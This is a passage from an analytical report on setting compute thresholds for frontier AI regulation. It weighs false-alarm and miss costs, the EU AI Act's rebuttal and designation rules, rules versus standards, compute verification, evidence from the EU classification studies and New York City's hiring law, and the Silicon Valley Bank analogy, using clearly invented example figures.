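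Sacks gave no figure for the cost in the remarks that EconoTimes reports. Official estimates for other parts of AI law usually multiply the hours a task takes by wages. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment covered finished high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. It estimated that, for an average system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9 percent of the price. A supporting study estimated that a quality-management system would cost a company that had none €193,000 to €330,000.

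Those estimates predate the European duties on general-purpose models and cannot be used as the cost of the systemic-risk tier. They do show how much more it can cost to set up a compliance system than to comply for each product. The same distinction matters for frontier models. An invented budget to illustrate it assumes five staff at $400,000 each for a company's own tests and reports, and $1 million for each outside audit.

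| Duties | Yearly cost | Share for a developer spending $50 million a year | Share for a developer spending $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification only | $20,000 | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| Own safety framework, tests and reports | $2 million | 4% | 0.2% |
| Own work plus one outside audit | $3 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| Own work plus three outside audits | $5 million | 10% | 0.5% |

The second row resembles what California requires of a large developer, and the third what Illinois will require from 2028. The fourth corresponds to a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The cost of false alarms depends heavily on the duties they trigger, as well as on their number. With these figures, 40 false alarms at 40 different companies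 cost $800,000 a year under a notification rule and $200 million under the heaviest rule.

The total cost also depends on how many companies built the models. If the 40 models came from five developers, each with one compliance team and one audit schedule, the heaviest regime would cost $25 million instead of $200 million. Anthropic's framework mostly follows this pattern. A developer would publish one risk report every six months covering all its models. It would owe a separate document only if a new model was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, or if it released the model with materially weaker safeguards. A developer already under the rule would therefore pay very little extra for one more mediocre model.

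Security could cost more than all the reports. The framework calls for protecting the whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, with regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. A frontier laboratory has strong commercial reasons to do this anyway, but a company with a harmless model may have no reason beyond the framework to protect it so heavily.

A licensing requirement would also delay releases, though none of the four enacted laws has one. A two-month wait for a product earning $10 million a month would postpone $20 million in revenue, four times the yearly cost in the table's last row. Anthropic's June framework includes a milder option, under which an agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation. A missing report would count as a violation, so the agency could seek to block a harmless model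 because of a paperwork error.

The leaked bill makes that much less likely. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and catastrophic in scale. Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warns that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Such checks would make false alarms cheaper, but they would also reduce the benefit of flagging a dangerous model.

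Some of the spending on false alarms produces useful information. Every harmless model that an evaluator tests between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP helps correct the verification bias that hides misses in that range. Notification alone would not do this, because the regulator would learn that a model exists but not what it can do.

### The European rebuttal

Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets a provider contest the classification of a wrongly flagged model. When the provider notifies the Commission that its model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier.

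A provider that notifies the Commission before training ends has no finished model to test, so it can support its arguments against classification only with forecasts. Article 52 does not suspend the duties while the Commission decides. It also requires the provider to present its arguments with the notification, which leaves no obvious way to remove the classification from a model that was at the frontier at that time but has since fallen behind. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

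Outsiders cannot easily tell how often providers use the procedure. The Commission must publish its list of models with systemic risk, but it need not publish the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. If a large model is not on the list, the provider may have rebutted the presumption, or it may never have notified the Commission. A published yearly count of requests and outcomes would reveal no trade secrets and would give analysts a direct, if partial, measure of false alarms.

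The effect on the error rates depends on who applies. If *F* is the number of false alarms, *a* the share of their providers who apply and *k* the share of those applications that the Commission accepts, then

false alarms remaining = *F*(1 − *ak*).

Suppose the line flags 60 models, of which 40 are harmless. If half of the 40 providers apply and the Commission accepts 80 percent of their cases, 16 models leave the tier and 24 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 33 to 45 percent. If the Commission also wrongly releases one of the 20 dangerous models, precision is 44 percent and there is one more miss. Few providers will apply if the duties cost less than preparing a case, so the procedure mainly removes the false alarms that are expensive for providers.

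A rebuttal based on capability corrects errors only under the frontier target. Model F, one of the ten invented models, is behind the frontier but dangerous, because it has the abilities that a danger evaluation tests for. Its provider could truthfully argue that the most advanced models are much more capable. If the Commission accepted that argument as sufficient, it would correct a false alarm under the frontier target but create a miss under the danger target.

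### A crowded upper tier

False alarms also take up the regulator's time, because its staff must read what flagged developers send. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and adds that it blurs the difference between frontier models and the many other capable systems, making an exceptional regime less targeted. The resulting loss of supervision can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold.

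Suppose a regulator has 600 staff-days a year to examine models, and the chance of finding a serious problem in a dangerous model after *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/30). A 30-day examination of a dangerous model then has a 63 percent chance of finding a serious problem.

| Approach | Models flagged | Dangerous models among them | Days per model | Problems found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High line | 10 | 6 | 60 | 5.2 |
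| Low line, equal attention | 60 | 15 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Low line, one day each, then the 20 most worrying | 60 | 15 | 1, then 27 | 7.1 |

When the regulator gives every flagged model equal attention, the lower line flags two and a half times as many dangerous models, but the regulator finds fewer problems. The last row assumes that a day's reading lets the regulator pick 20 models that include 12 of the 15 dangerous ones, and that the regulator finds no problems during this first day. Under those assumptions, the lower line is clearly better. If the first reading did no better than chance, the 20 models would include only five dangerous ones, and the regulator would find about three problems, fewer than with either of the other approaches.

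Whether a lower threshold helps therefore depends partly on how informative the filings are. SB 53 requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of their internal catastrophic-risk assessments even when nothing has changed, and Reason Foundation worries that routine filings could make the few important ones hard to find. Fifty developers would send 200 summaries a year. If developers instead had to report promptly when an assessment changed and otherwise send a one-line confirmation, the regulator would have much less to read and could spot the worrying cases more easily.

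## What bright-line rules save, and how verbal tests perform instead

A legislator could replace the compute threshold with a verbal test that describes what the threshold is a proxy for, such as "models that could help cause a catastrophe". Someone would then have to decide whether each model fits the words. A bright-line rule saves most of that work because it depends on one easily checked fact. Whether this justifies the rule's errors depends on how much work it saves and how many errors people make when they apply a verbal test instead.

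### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyses this choice in economic terms. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, when it judges what a driver did. Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers must find out in advance where the line belongs. Standards take more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would think and the court then has to decide.

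A rule therefore pays when people apply it often. If *W* is the cost of writing a law and *a* the cost of applying it to one case, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

(*W* of the rule − *W* of the standard) / (*a* of the standard − *a* of the rule).

Suppose the research behind a compute threshold costs $5 million and drafting a verbal test costs $1 million. Suppose also that checking a model against the threshold costs $2,000, while applying the verbal test costs $50,000 in lawyers and some testing. The threshold is cheaper overall from the 84th model on. For the 324 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025, it would save about $11.6 million.

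That saving is small compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent. If the threshold missed five more dangerous models than the verbal test, an average loss to society of $2.3 million per extra miss would cancel the saving. A 1 in 400 chance of $1 billion in damage is already an expected loss of $2.5 million. Administrative savings can therefore justify a compute threshold only if a verbal test would catch few additional dangerous models in practice.

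Writing the rule is also recurring work, because a fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. California reviews its definitions every year, with no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Kaplow distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is set. A compute threshold makes errors mainly because it is simple. It uses one fact, but danger depends on many. Lawmakers could write a more detailed rule and still set its content in advance. Europe's list of high-risk AI uses is an intermediate case. Lawmakers wrote the list beforehand but left companies and courts to work out what terms such as "safety component" mean, so applying it costs nearly as much as applying a standard.

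Kaplow also argues that people who can easily find out what a law requires are more likely to follow it. A developer that knows its next model will be in the upper tier can protect the model's parameters from the first day of training. Under a vague standard, it might learn that it had to do so only after a dispute. But a clear rule also lets a developer calculate exactly how much to shrink a training run to stay out of the upper tier.

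### Compute as a first filter

Much of Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a measure is administrative and does not rest on the link between compute and risk, which Hooker disputes. A developer can calculate its training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure without learning the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler would tie crude measures to duties that are provisional and cost little to meet. Crossing a compute threshold could trigger notification, testing and temporary precautions, and the test results would determine which precautions stay. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, lists much the same advantages and also treats the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny.

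California adopted similar criteria for revising SB 53. According to the text reproduced by the California Department of Technology, the department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. It must also consult outsiders and consider definitions in federal law and international standards. The statute aims to apply "frontier model" to models at the frontier, which is a relative target. But the listed considerations do not require the department to estimate how many frontier models the definition misses.

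Four possible tests do unevenly on California's three practical criteria.

| Test | Known before training starts? | Simple to determine? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the developer has planned every stage | Yes, except near the line | Only with the developer's or data centre's records |
| Last year's revenue | For the current year only | Yes | Yes, for companies that publish accounts |
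| Number of users | No | Fairly | Only if the company publishes the number |
| Danger evaluation | No | No | Only with access to the model |

Compute is the only one of the four that a developer can know well in advance, though later training can still push a model past the threshold, as when a developer adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a run of 7 × 10^25. Under California's "intends to use" wording, a developer with firm plans can tell early whether the rule applies, but an outsider cannot easily check what the developer intended.

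Compute is also simple to determine, except close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but consider the details unimportant while the compute of large runs quadruples every year. At that rate, the typical gap between the two main methods, a factor of 1.4, equals about three months of growth. That is precise enough for a regulator who wants to know when the frontier will pass a threshold, but not for a company whose two estimates fall on opposite sides of it.

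Heim and Koessler would simplify the count by including only compute from the main training run. When they wrote in 2024, later training usually added about 1 percent to that compute, and at most about 14 percent, in the large models they knew of. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, so a count that left it out would be simpler than the European and American counts but less accurate.

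Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute filter, the law would have to require an expensive danger evaluation of every new model, which would ruin many start-ups. If an evaluation costs $200,000, testing all 324 models above 10^23 FLOP would cost about $65 million, and testing only the 33 above 10^25 would cost $6.6 million. Any cheap filter that selected equally few models, such as a score on general benchmarks, would save as much. Transformer preferred compute because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But McCandlish has stated that several Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, which weakens that reason.

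### Who can verify a secret number

Heim and Koessler claim that outsiders can verify compute mainly through cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These companies can share those facts without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Chip-hours are better evidence that a developer stayed below the 10^26 FLOP line than that it crossed it. Reaching the line in 100 days would take about 5,800 H100 chips running at their full 8-bit speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, so a developer that rented fewer for that period stayed below it. At 16-bit precision and 20 percent of peak speed, it would take about 58,000 chips. Between those numbers, the cloud company cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether the developer crossed the line. Even 100,000 chips would not prove that it did, because the developer may have used them for several models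 or to answer users' questions.

If a developer rented from two cloud companies, each would hold only half the record. Some of the largest developers, including Google, Meta and xAI, also run their own data centres, so no independent company holds the record. A regulator would then need legal access to the developer's logs. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly outside audits, and the auditors could check compute. But the requirement covers only large frontier developers, so a company that classifies all its models as below the line does not have to hire an auditor to confirm it.

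The public can currently verify very little, because outside estimates of compute are often missing or rough. When a company publishes no SB 53 report for a new model, outsiders often cannot tell whether the model was below the line or the company broke the law. American law doesn't make a developer report the compute of a model it considers below the line, so the developer may never have to lie about it. Transformer finds it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie about it to the government, with a good chance of being caught. That may be right about outright lies to a regulator that asks.

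Heim and Koessler cite a European precedent that deals with this problem better. The Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most platforms below that figure must also publish their user numbers every six months, so anyone can see which ones are close to it. An AI law could require every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a compute range, such as "between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP". This would reveal little about the developer's methods but would show outsiders which models the developer had classified as below the threshold.

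### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act uses a mostly verbal test for finished systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in the Act. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or education, unless an exemption applies. The company usually makes the initial judgement itself.

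*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the German initiative appliedAI, applied the draft Act's rules to 106 business systems from a public library. It assessed whether each was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act prohibited it and, if not, whether it was high-risk.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
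| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The wording of the rules gave clearer answers for some business functions than for others. The reviewers classified nine of the ten human resources systems as high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems as low-risk, but found seven of the ten accounting and finance systems unclear. For example, they had trouble deciding whether a bank that must by law look for money laundering is enforcing the law on behalf of the state, which would have made its software high-risk.

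An unclear result is not itself an error, but it can lead companies to misclassify a system. Suppose half of the 42 unclear systems are really high-risk, leaving out the possibly prohibited one. If companies treated every unclear system as low-risk, they would identify 19 of 40 high-risk systems, a sensitivity of 48 percent. If they treated every unclear system as high-risk, they would identify all 40 but add 21 false alarms, for a precision of 66 percent. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, whereas officials in Brussels suggested that most unclear cases could be low-risk.

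The 40 percent figure probably overstates how hard it is for a company to classify its own product. The appliedAI Institute, the initiative's non-profit arm, notes in its *Risk Classification Database* that missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear results. The analysis also predates the final text and leaves out the exemption for listed uses that pose little risk.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups with 2,451 uses of AI and classified each company by its riskiest use. Reviewers could not classify 69 of the companies (11 percent). Of the other 559, 142 (25 percent) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk. The unclear share was 40 percent in the earlier study, but the two studies looked at different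 companies and counted different things, so the drop does not measure how much the final text helped. Both studies ignored the exemption, so both may overstate the high-risk share.

The 2026 study comes closest to measuring error rates. Five language models classified each use by majority vote, and two people then checked the result. Measured against the final human labels, the models caught all 142 high-risk companies and wrongly flagged 55 of the other 417, giving a sensitivity of 100 percent, a specificity of 87 percent and a precision of 72 percent. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own and may have accepted some mistakes. They also exclude the 69 hardest cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, and current ones may do better. If software can apply a verbal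 test reliably for a few dollars, rules lose much of the cost advantage that Kaplow's analysis gives them.

People who classify systems without such software also have trouble with the terms. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one large industrial company a web tool that led them through the Act's questions. The researchers watched 11 of them use it, and the other 67 used it alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those mentioned the one about outside assessments under other product laws. Several of the 11 answered the questions on prohibited uses by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the questions were about its intended use. This often led to a wrong classification.

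The 31 percent figure measures reported difficulty, not errors. Some people who reported difficulty may still have answered correctly, and others may have answered wrongly without noticing. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that "safety component" has a different meaning in the EU's machinery law, so an engineer who knows that law well could confidently misread the AI Act.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories on 19 May 2026, almost two years after the Act became law. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start only in December 2027. A legislator who chooses a verbal test to reduce drafting work may therefore be postponing much of that work.

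Few developers should be unsure which side of a compute threshold they are on. If estimates can be off by the 30 percent the Commission allows, and the number of models again rises threefold for each tenfold fall in compute, about 10 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP are so close to 10^25 that an honest estimate could put them on either side. That is 3 percent, whereas 11 to 40 percent of cases were unclear in the two appliedAI studies. The threshold's advantage here is certainty rather than accuracy, since a developer can be sure that its model is above the threshold even if the model is harmless.

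Disagreement between reviewers would give a lower limit on the error rate of a verbal test, even without a reference standard. If two people classify the same 100 systems as high-risk or not and disagree about 20, one of them must be wrong each time. That makes at least 20 errors in 200 judgements, an average error rate of at least 10 percent. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both reviewers may misread the law in the same way. The 2023 study raised the question of whether different people would agree on its unclear cases but did not test this. In the 2026 study, the two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, and the institute published only the final labels.

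### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on a verbal test that companies apply themselves, and nobody checks their answers. The law covers an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to obtain a yearly independent audit of it for racial and gender bias, post the results online, and notify applicants.

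Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The law covers the software's use if an employer gives its score 40 percent of the weight and no other factor more than 30 percent, but not if the employer gives the score 30 percent and an interview 40 percent. Only the employer knows the weights, and it may never have written them down.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices (3 percent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have kept the results private, or have posted them where the students didn't look. The study's term for this situation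 is "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

The number of employers with a covered tool is unknown. If 5 percent of the 391 had one, the 18 that posted an audit would be about 90 percent of covered employers. If 20 percent had one, that share would be 23 percent, and if 50 percent did, it would be 9 percent. Even the true share would not measure the sensitivity of the verbal test, because the employers that failed to post would include both those that misclassified their tools and those that ignored the law.

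The posted audits are also probably not typical. Almost all reported that the less-selected groups were chosen at more than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. An employer with worse results has good reason to keep them private. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The cases that would count against the rule therefore tend to be missing from the data, as are dangerous models that nobody tests.

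In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, reproduced by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city also had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. AI Audits USA, a website about the law, reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

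If the 17 violations involved 17 different companies, the two offices disagreed about at least 16 of the 32 companies. In that case, they made at least 16 errors in 64 judgements, or 25 percent. The real figure may be lower, because one company could account for several violations and the Comptroller called them only potential. The reviews also covered whether companies had done what the law requires, not just whether the law applied to them.

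A compute threshold shares one of these weaknesses, because the public can learn little from a missing report while compute figures stay secret. But an inspector with a developer's logs could settle whether a model is over the threshold, whereas one with full access to an employer's files might still have to argue about how much weight a manager gave to a score.

These studies cover business software and hiring tools, mostly with companies judging themselves, and none measures how often a verbal test misses dangerous AI models. A public agency with expert testers would probably do better, at a higher cost per model. But critics who compare a compute threshold with a perfect reading of the law's purpose are assuming that a verbal test makes no errors, and the studies undermine that assumption.

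### Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law has a bright-line rule based on a bank's total assets, a figure that is public and audited. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter requirements to apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

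The parent company of Silicon Valley Bank had about $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, barely above the old line, and about $212 billion five years later, still below the new one. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Total assets were a poor guide to its risk. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to run, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose.

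The earlier rules would have required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022. Regulators would have had roughly three months' warning, though nobody can show that this would have saved the bank.

The old line would also have flagged many banks that did not fail. The 2018 law released about two dozen banks from automatic strict supervision. Keeping them in the upper tier would have caught one failure, a precision of about 4 percent if the target is banks that fail. As with AI models, this method counts a bank that strict supervision keeps safe as a false alarm.

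The threshold was only part of the cause of the failure. The Federal Reserve could have applied stricter requirements to a bank of this size, but in 2019 it chose a lighter set for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Its supervisors had also noticed many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The European Commission has a comparable safeguard in its power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP, which also depends on officials being willing to use it.

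Two other banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months of Silicon Valley Bank. Neither had a holding company, so no threshold for holding companies, however low, would have covered them. Similarly, California's law may not cover a model trained only on DNA, however low its threshold is set.

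## Setting the cutoff and combining several tests

If one in 25 of the banks that Congress released from strict supervision in 2018 was going to fail, supervising all 25 strictly was worthwhile only if preventing that failure would have saved more than 24 times the cost of supervising a sound bank. A legislator can use the same reasoning to set a cutoff for AI models.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model belongs to the target class, given the facts that the screening rule uses. Let *C*fa be the cost of a false alarm and *C*miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the model is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected loss from flagging it is (1 − *p*) × *C*fa. The expected loss from leaving it alone is *p* × *C*miss. Flagging is the better choice when *p* × *C*miss is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*fa, which rearranges to

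*p* > *C*fa / (*C*fa + *C*miss).

If a false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs $500 million, the cutoff is a 1/501 probability that the model is harmful, or about 0.2 percent, so the regulator should flag a model even when 499 of every 500 models like it are harmless.

The cost of a miss is only the damage that the upper tier's duties would have prevented, minus what the developer would have spent on them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 20 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the duties would cut that chance by a tenth, they would prevent $500 million of damage on average. If they would cut it by only a thousandth, they would prevent $5 million. If the duties cost $1 million, the net cost of a miss in the second case is $4 million, and the cutoff rises to 20 percent.

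To convert a probability cutoff into a compute threshold, the legislator also needs to know how the share of dangerous models changes with compute. In an invented example, that share is 40 percent above 10^26 FLOP, 10 percent between 10^25 and 10^26, 2.5 percent between 10^24 and 10^25, and 0.5 percent between 10^23 and 10^24. Each cell of the table gives the probability cutoff and the lowest compute threshold it justifies.

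| Cost of a false alarm | Miss costs $50 million | Miss costs $500 million | Miss costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (notification only) | 0.04%; 10^23 | 0.004%; 10^23 | 0.0004%; 10^23 |
| $1 million | 2.0%; 10^24 | 0.2%; 10^23 | 0.02%; 10^23 |
| $20 million (heavy duties, delayed release) | 29%; 10^26 | 3.8%; 10^25 | 0.4%; 10^23 |

The example stops at 10^23 FLOP, so the right cutoff in those cells could be even lower. The right cutoff varies by a factor of at least 1,000 across the table, although the models are the same. People who agree about how dangerous models are can therefore disagree about whether to set the cutoff at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP because they have different duties in mind.

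Light duties make false alarms less costly, which supports a low line, but they usually prevent less harm too. If notification prevented only $500,000 of damage per dangerous model, the cutoff for a $20,000 duty would be 4 percent and the line would go back up to 10^25. Notification is worth requiring at a low line mainly if the regulator uses it to decide which models to examine.

The decision to lower a compute threshold should depend on the share of dangerous models among those the change adds, not among all flagged models. Suppose there are 10 models above 10^26 FLOP, 4 of them dangerous, and 50 between 10^25 and 10^26, 5 of them dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds 50 models, of which 10 percent are dangerous. The change is therefore right whenever the cutoff probability is below 10 percent, even though it reduces precision from 40 to 15 percent.

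A critic can also work backwards from an existing cutoff to the cost of a miss that it implies. If 10 percent of the models just below 10^26 FLOP are dangerous, leaving them out is right only if a miss costs less than nine times as much as a false alarm. If the duties cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier budget for California's large developers, a miss would have to cost less than $18 million. Few legislators would defend that figure in public, though nobody yet knows whether the dangerous share is close to 10 percent.

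There are no agreed values for these costs. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Other industries often set a limit on risk instead of a price on harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Choosing such a limit still means weighing harm against benefits and the cost of precautions, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this.

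### Requiring both tests, or accepting either

A law that uses two tests can place a model in the upper tier if it meets both, or if it meets at least one. For example, one test might have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and the other a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. We assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that among dangerous models, and separately among harmless ones, the result of one test doesn't help predict the other's.

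If the law requires both tests to flag a model, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, and the chance of flagging a harmless model is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. If either test is enough, a dangerous model goes unflagged only when both tests miss it, so sensitivity rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98 percent, but specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent.

The table applies this to 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous. Under light duties, a false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs $500 million. Under heavy duties, a false alarm costs $20 million, and the table uses $50 million for a miss to show the opposite case.

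| Rule | Caught | False alarms | Cost of errors, light duties | Cost of errors, heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 18 | 49 | $1.05 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Second test alone | 16 | 98 | $2.10 billion | $2.16 billion |
| Both required | 14.4 | 4.9 | $2.80 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Either is enough | 19.6 | 142 | $0.34 billion | $2.86 billion |

Accepting either test is by far the best rule in one column and the worst in the other. A drafter who writes "and" when the harm from each type of error favors "or" can end up with a worse rule than a single test.

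The tests' errors are usually not independent, because the same things cause both tests to err. A rich company can buy more compute, earn more revenue and attract more users, so even its mediocre models can meet tests based on all three. A small company's distilled model can meet none of them, however dangerous it is. Suppose the results of two tests have a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous models and among harmless ones. Requiring a model to meet both tests then catches 15.6 dangerous models but raises 37 false alarms instead of 5, and the errors under heavy duties cost $0.96 billion, hardly less than with the first test alone. If a model has to meet only one of the two tests, the errors under light duties cost $0.91 billion instead of $0.34 billion.

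A second test helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The number of users is a promising test to combine with compute under an "or" rule, because small models are cheap to run and can therefore spread widely. The dollar cost of training adds little, because it largely measures the same thing as compute.

### What existing and proposed designs do

| Design | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds | Who measures |
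|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and revenue | False alarms at small companies | Misses at small companies | The developer, from its logs and accounts |
| Compute, then a capability evaluation | False alarms | Misses when testing is too weak | The developer, then expert testers |
| Compute or designation | Misses that officials notice | False alarms if officials misjudge a model | The developer, then the regulator |
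| Line relative to the largest run | False alarms from ageing models | Misses of dangerous models behind the frontier | Whoever knows the size of the largest run |
| Spending by the developer | Misses among big spenders' smaller models | Misses at small developers; false alarms among big spenders' weaker models | Accountants and auditors |
| Measured hazard levels | Both kinds, if the measurement is good | Both kinds, if it is poor | Government examiners |

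California's rule for large developers is an "and" rule, so it covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A California Assembly committee added the revenue threshold, at $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. Later amendments raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an Assembly analysis. A developer can avoid the rule by staying under either threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that companies might keep a training run just under the compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold.

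*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out a federal blueprint that would use spending in place of revenue. It would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These two tests overlap heavily. Jack Clark estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million to $100 million, so a company that has just completed one has nearly met the spending test. The spending test mainly excludes companies whose large run is more than a year old. Like the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little. The group also points out that a company's own engineers and lawyers can tell that it is covered without waiting for an official to decide.

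### Letting an evaluation clear a model

A capability evaluation after a compute filter works like an "and" rule, because it can only remove models from the upper tier. Suppose the filter flags 60 models, 15 of them dangerous. If the evaluation detects 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the harmless ones, it removes about 43 models from the upper tier, including 3 dangerous ones.

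About 7 percent of the cleared models (3 in 43) are dangerous, far above the 0.2 percent cutoff for duties that cost $1 million, so the regulator should not release any of them from those duties. If a miss costs $500 million, release makes sense only for duties that cost a harmless model's developer more than about $37 million. For the $1 million duties, the evaluation would have to detect more than 99 percent of dangerous models before a pass justified release.

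This is another reason to follow Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use compute as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and capability as the main trigger for further safety measures. The lighter duties should apply to every model the filter flags. The evaluation should determine only whether the heavier ones apply, such as a delayed release or costly security.

Incentives are also a problem when developers run their own evaluations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would encourage developers not to look for them. They add that such abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first arise. A law can weaken this incentive by treating any untested model above the compute threshold as dangerous, so that the developer has to test it to escape the heavier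 duties. The developer still has a reason to test weakly, so someone else should choose the tests or repeat a sample of them.

### Designation and relative lines

The EU's rule is an "or" rule because the Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this power complements the compute threshold by covering models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from a panel of scientific experts.

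The number of misses that designation corrects depends on how many of them officials notice. If the compute line catches 60 percent of the target class, officials learn of 30 percent of the rest, and they designate 80 percent of those, sensitivity rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 70 percent. If a scientific panel found twice as many, sensitivity would rise to 79 percent. Designation should add few false alarms because officials examine each model individually, but it comes late, often after the model's release.

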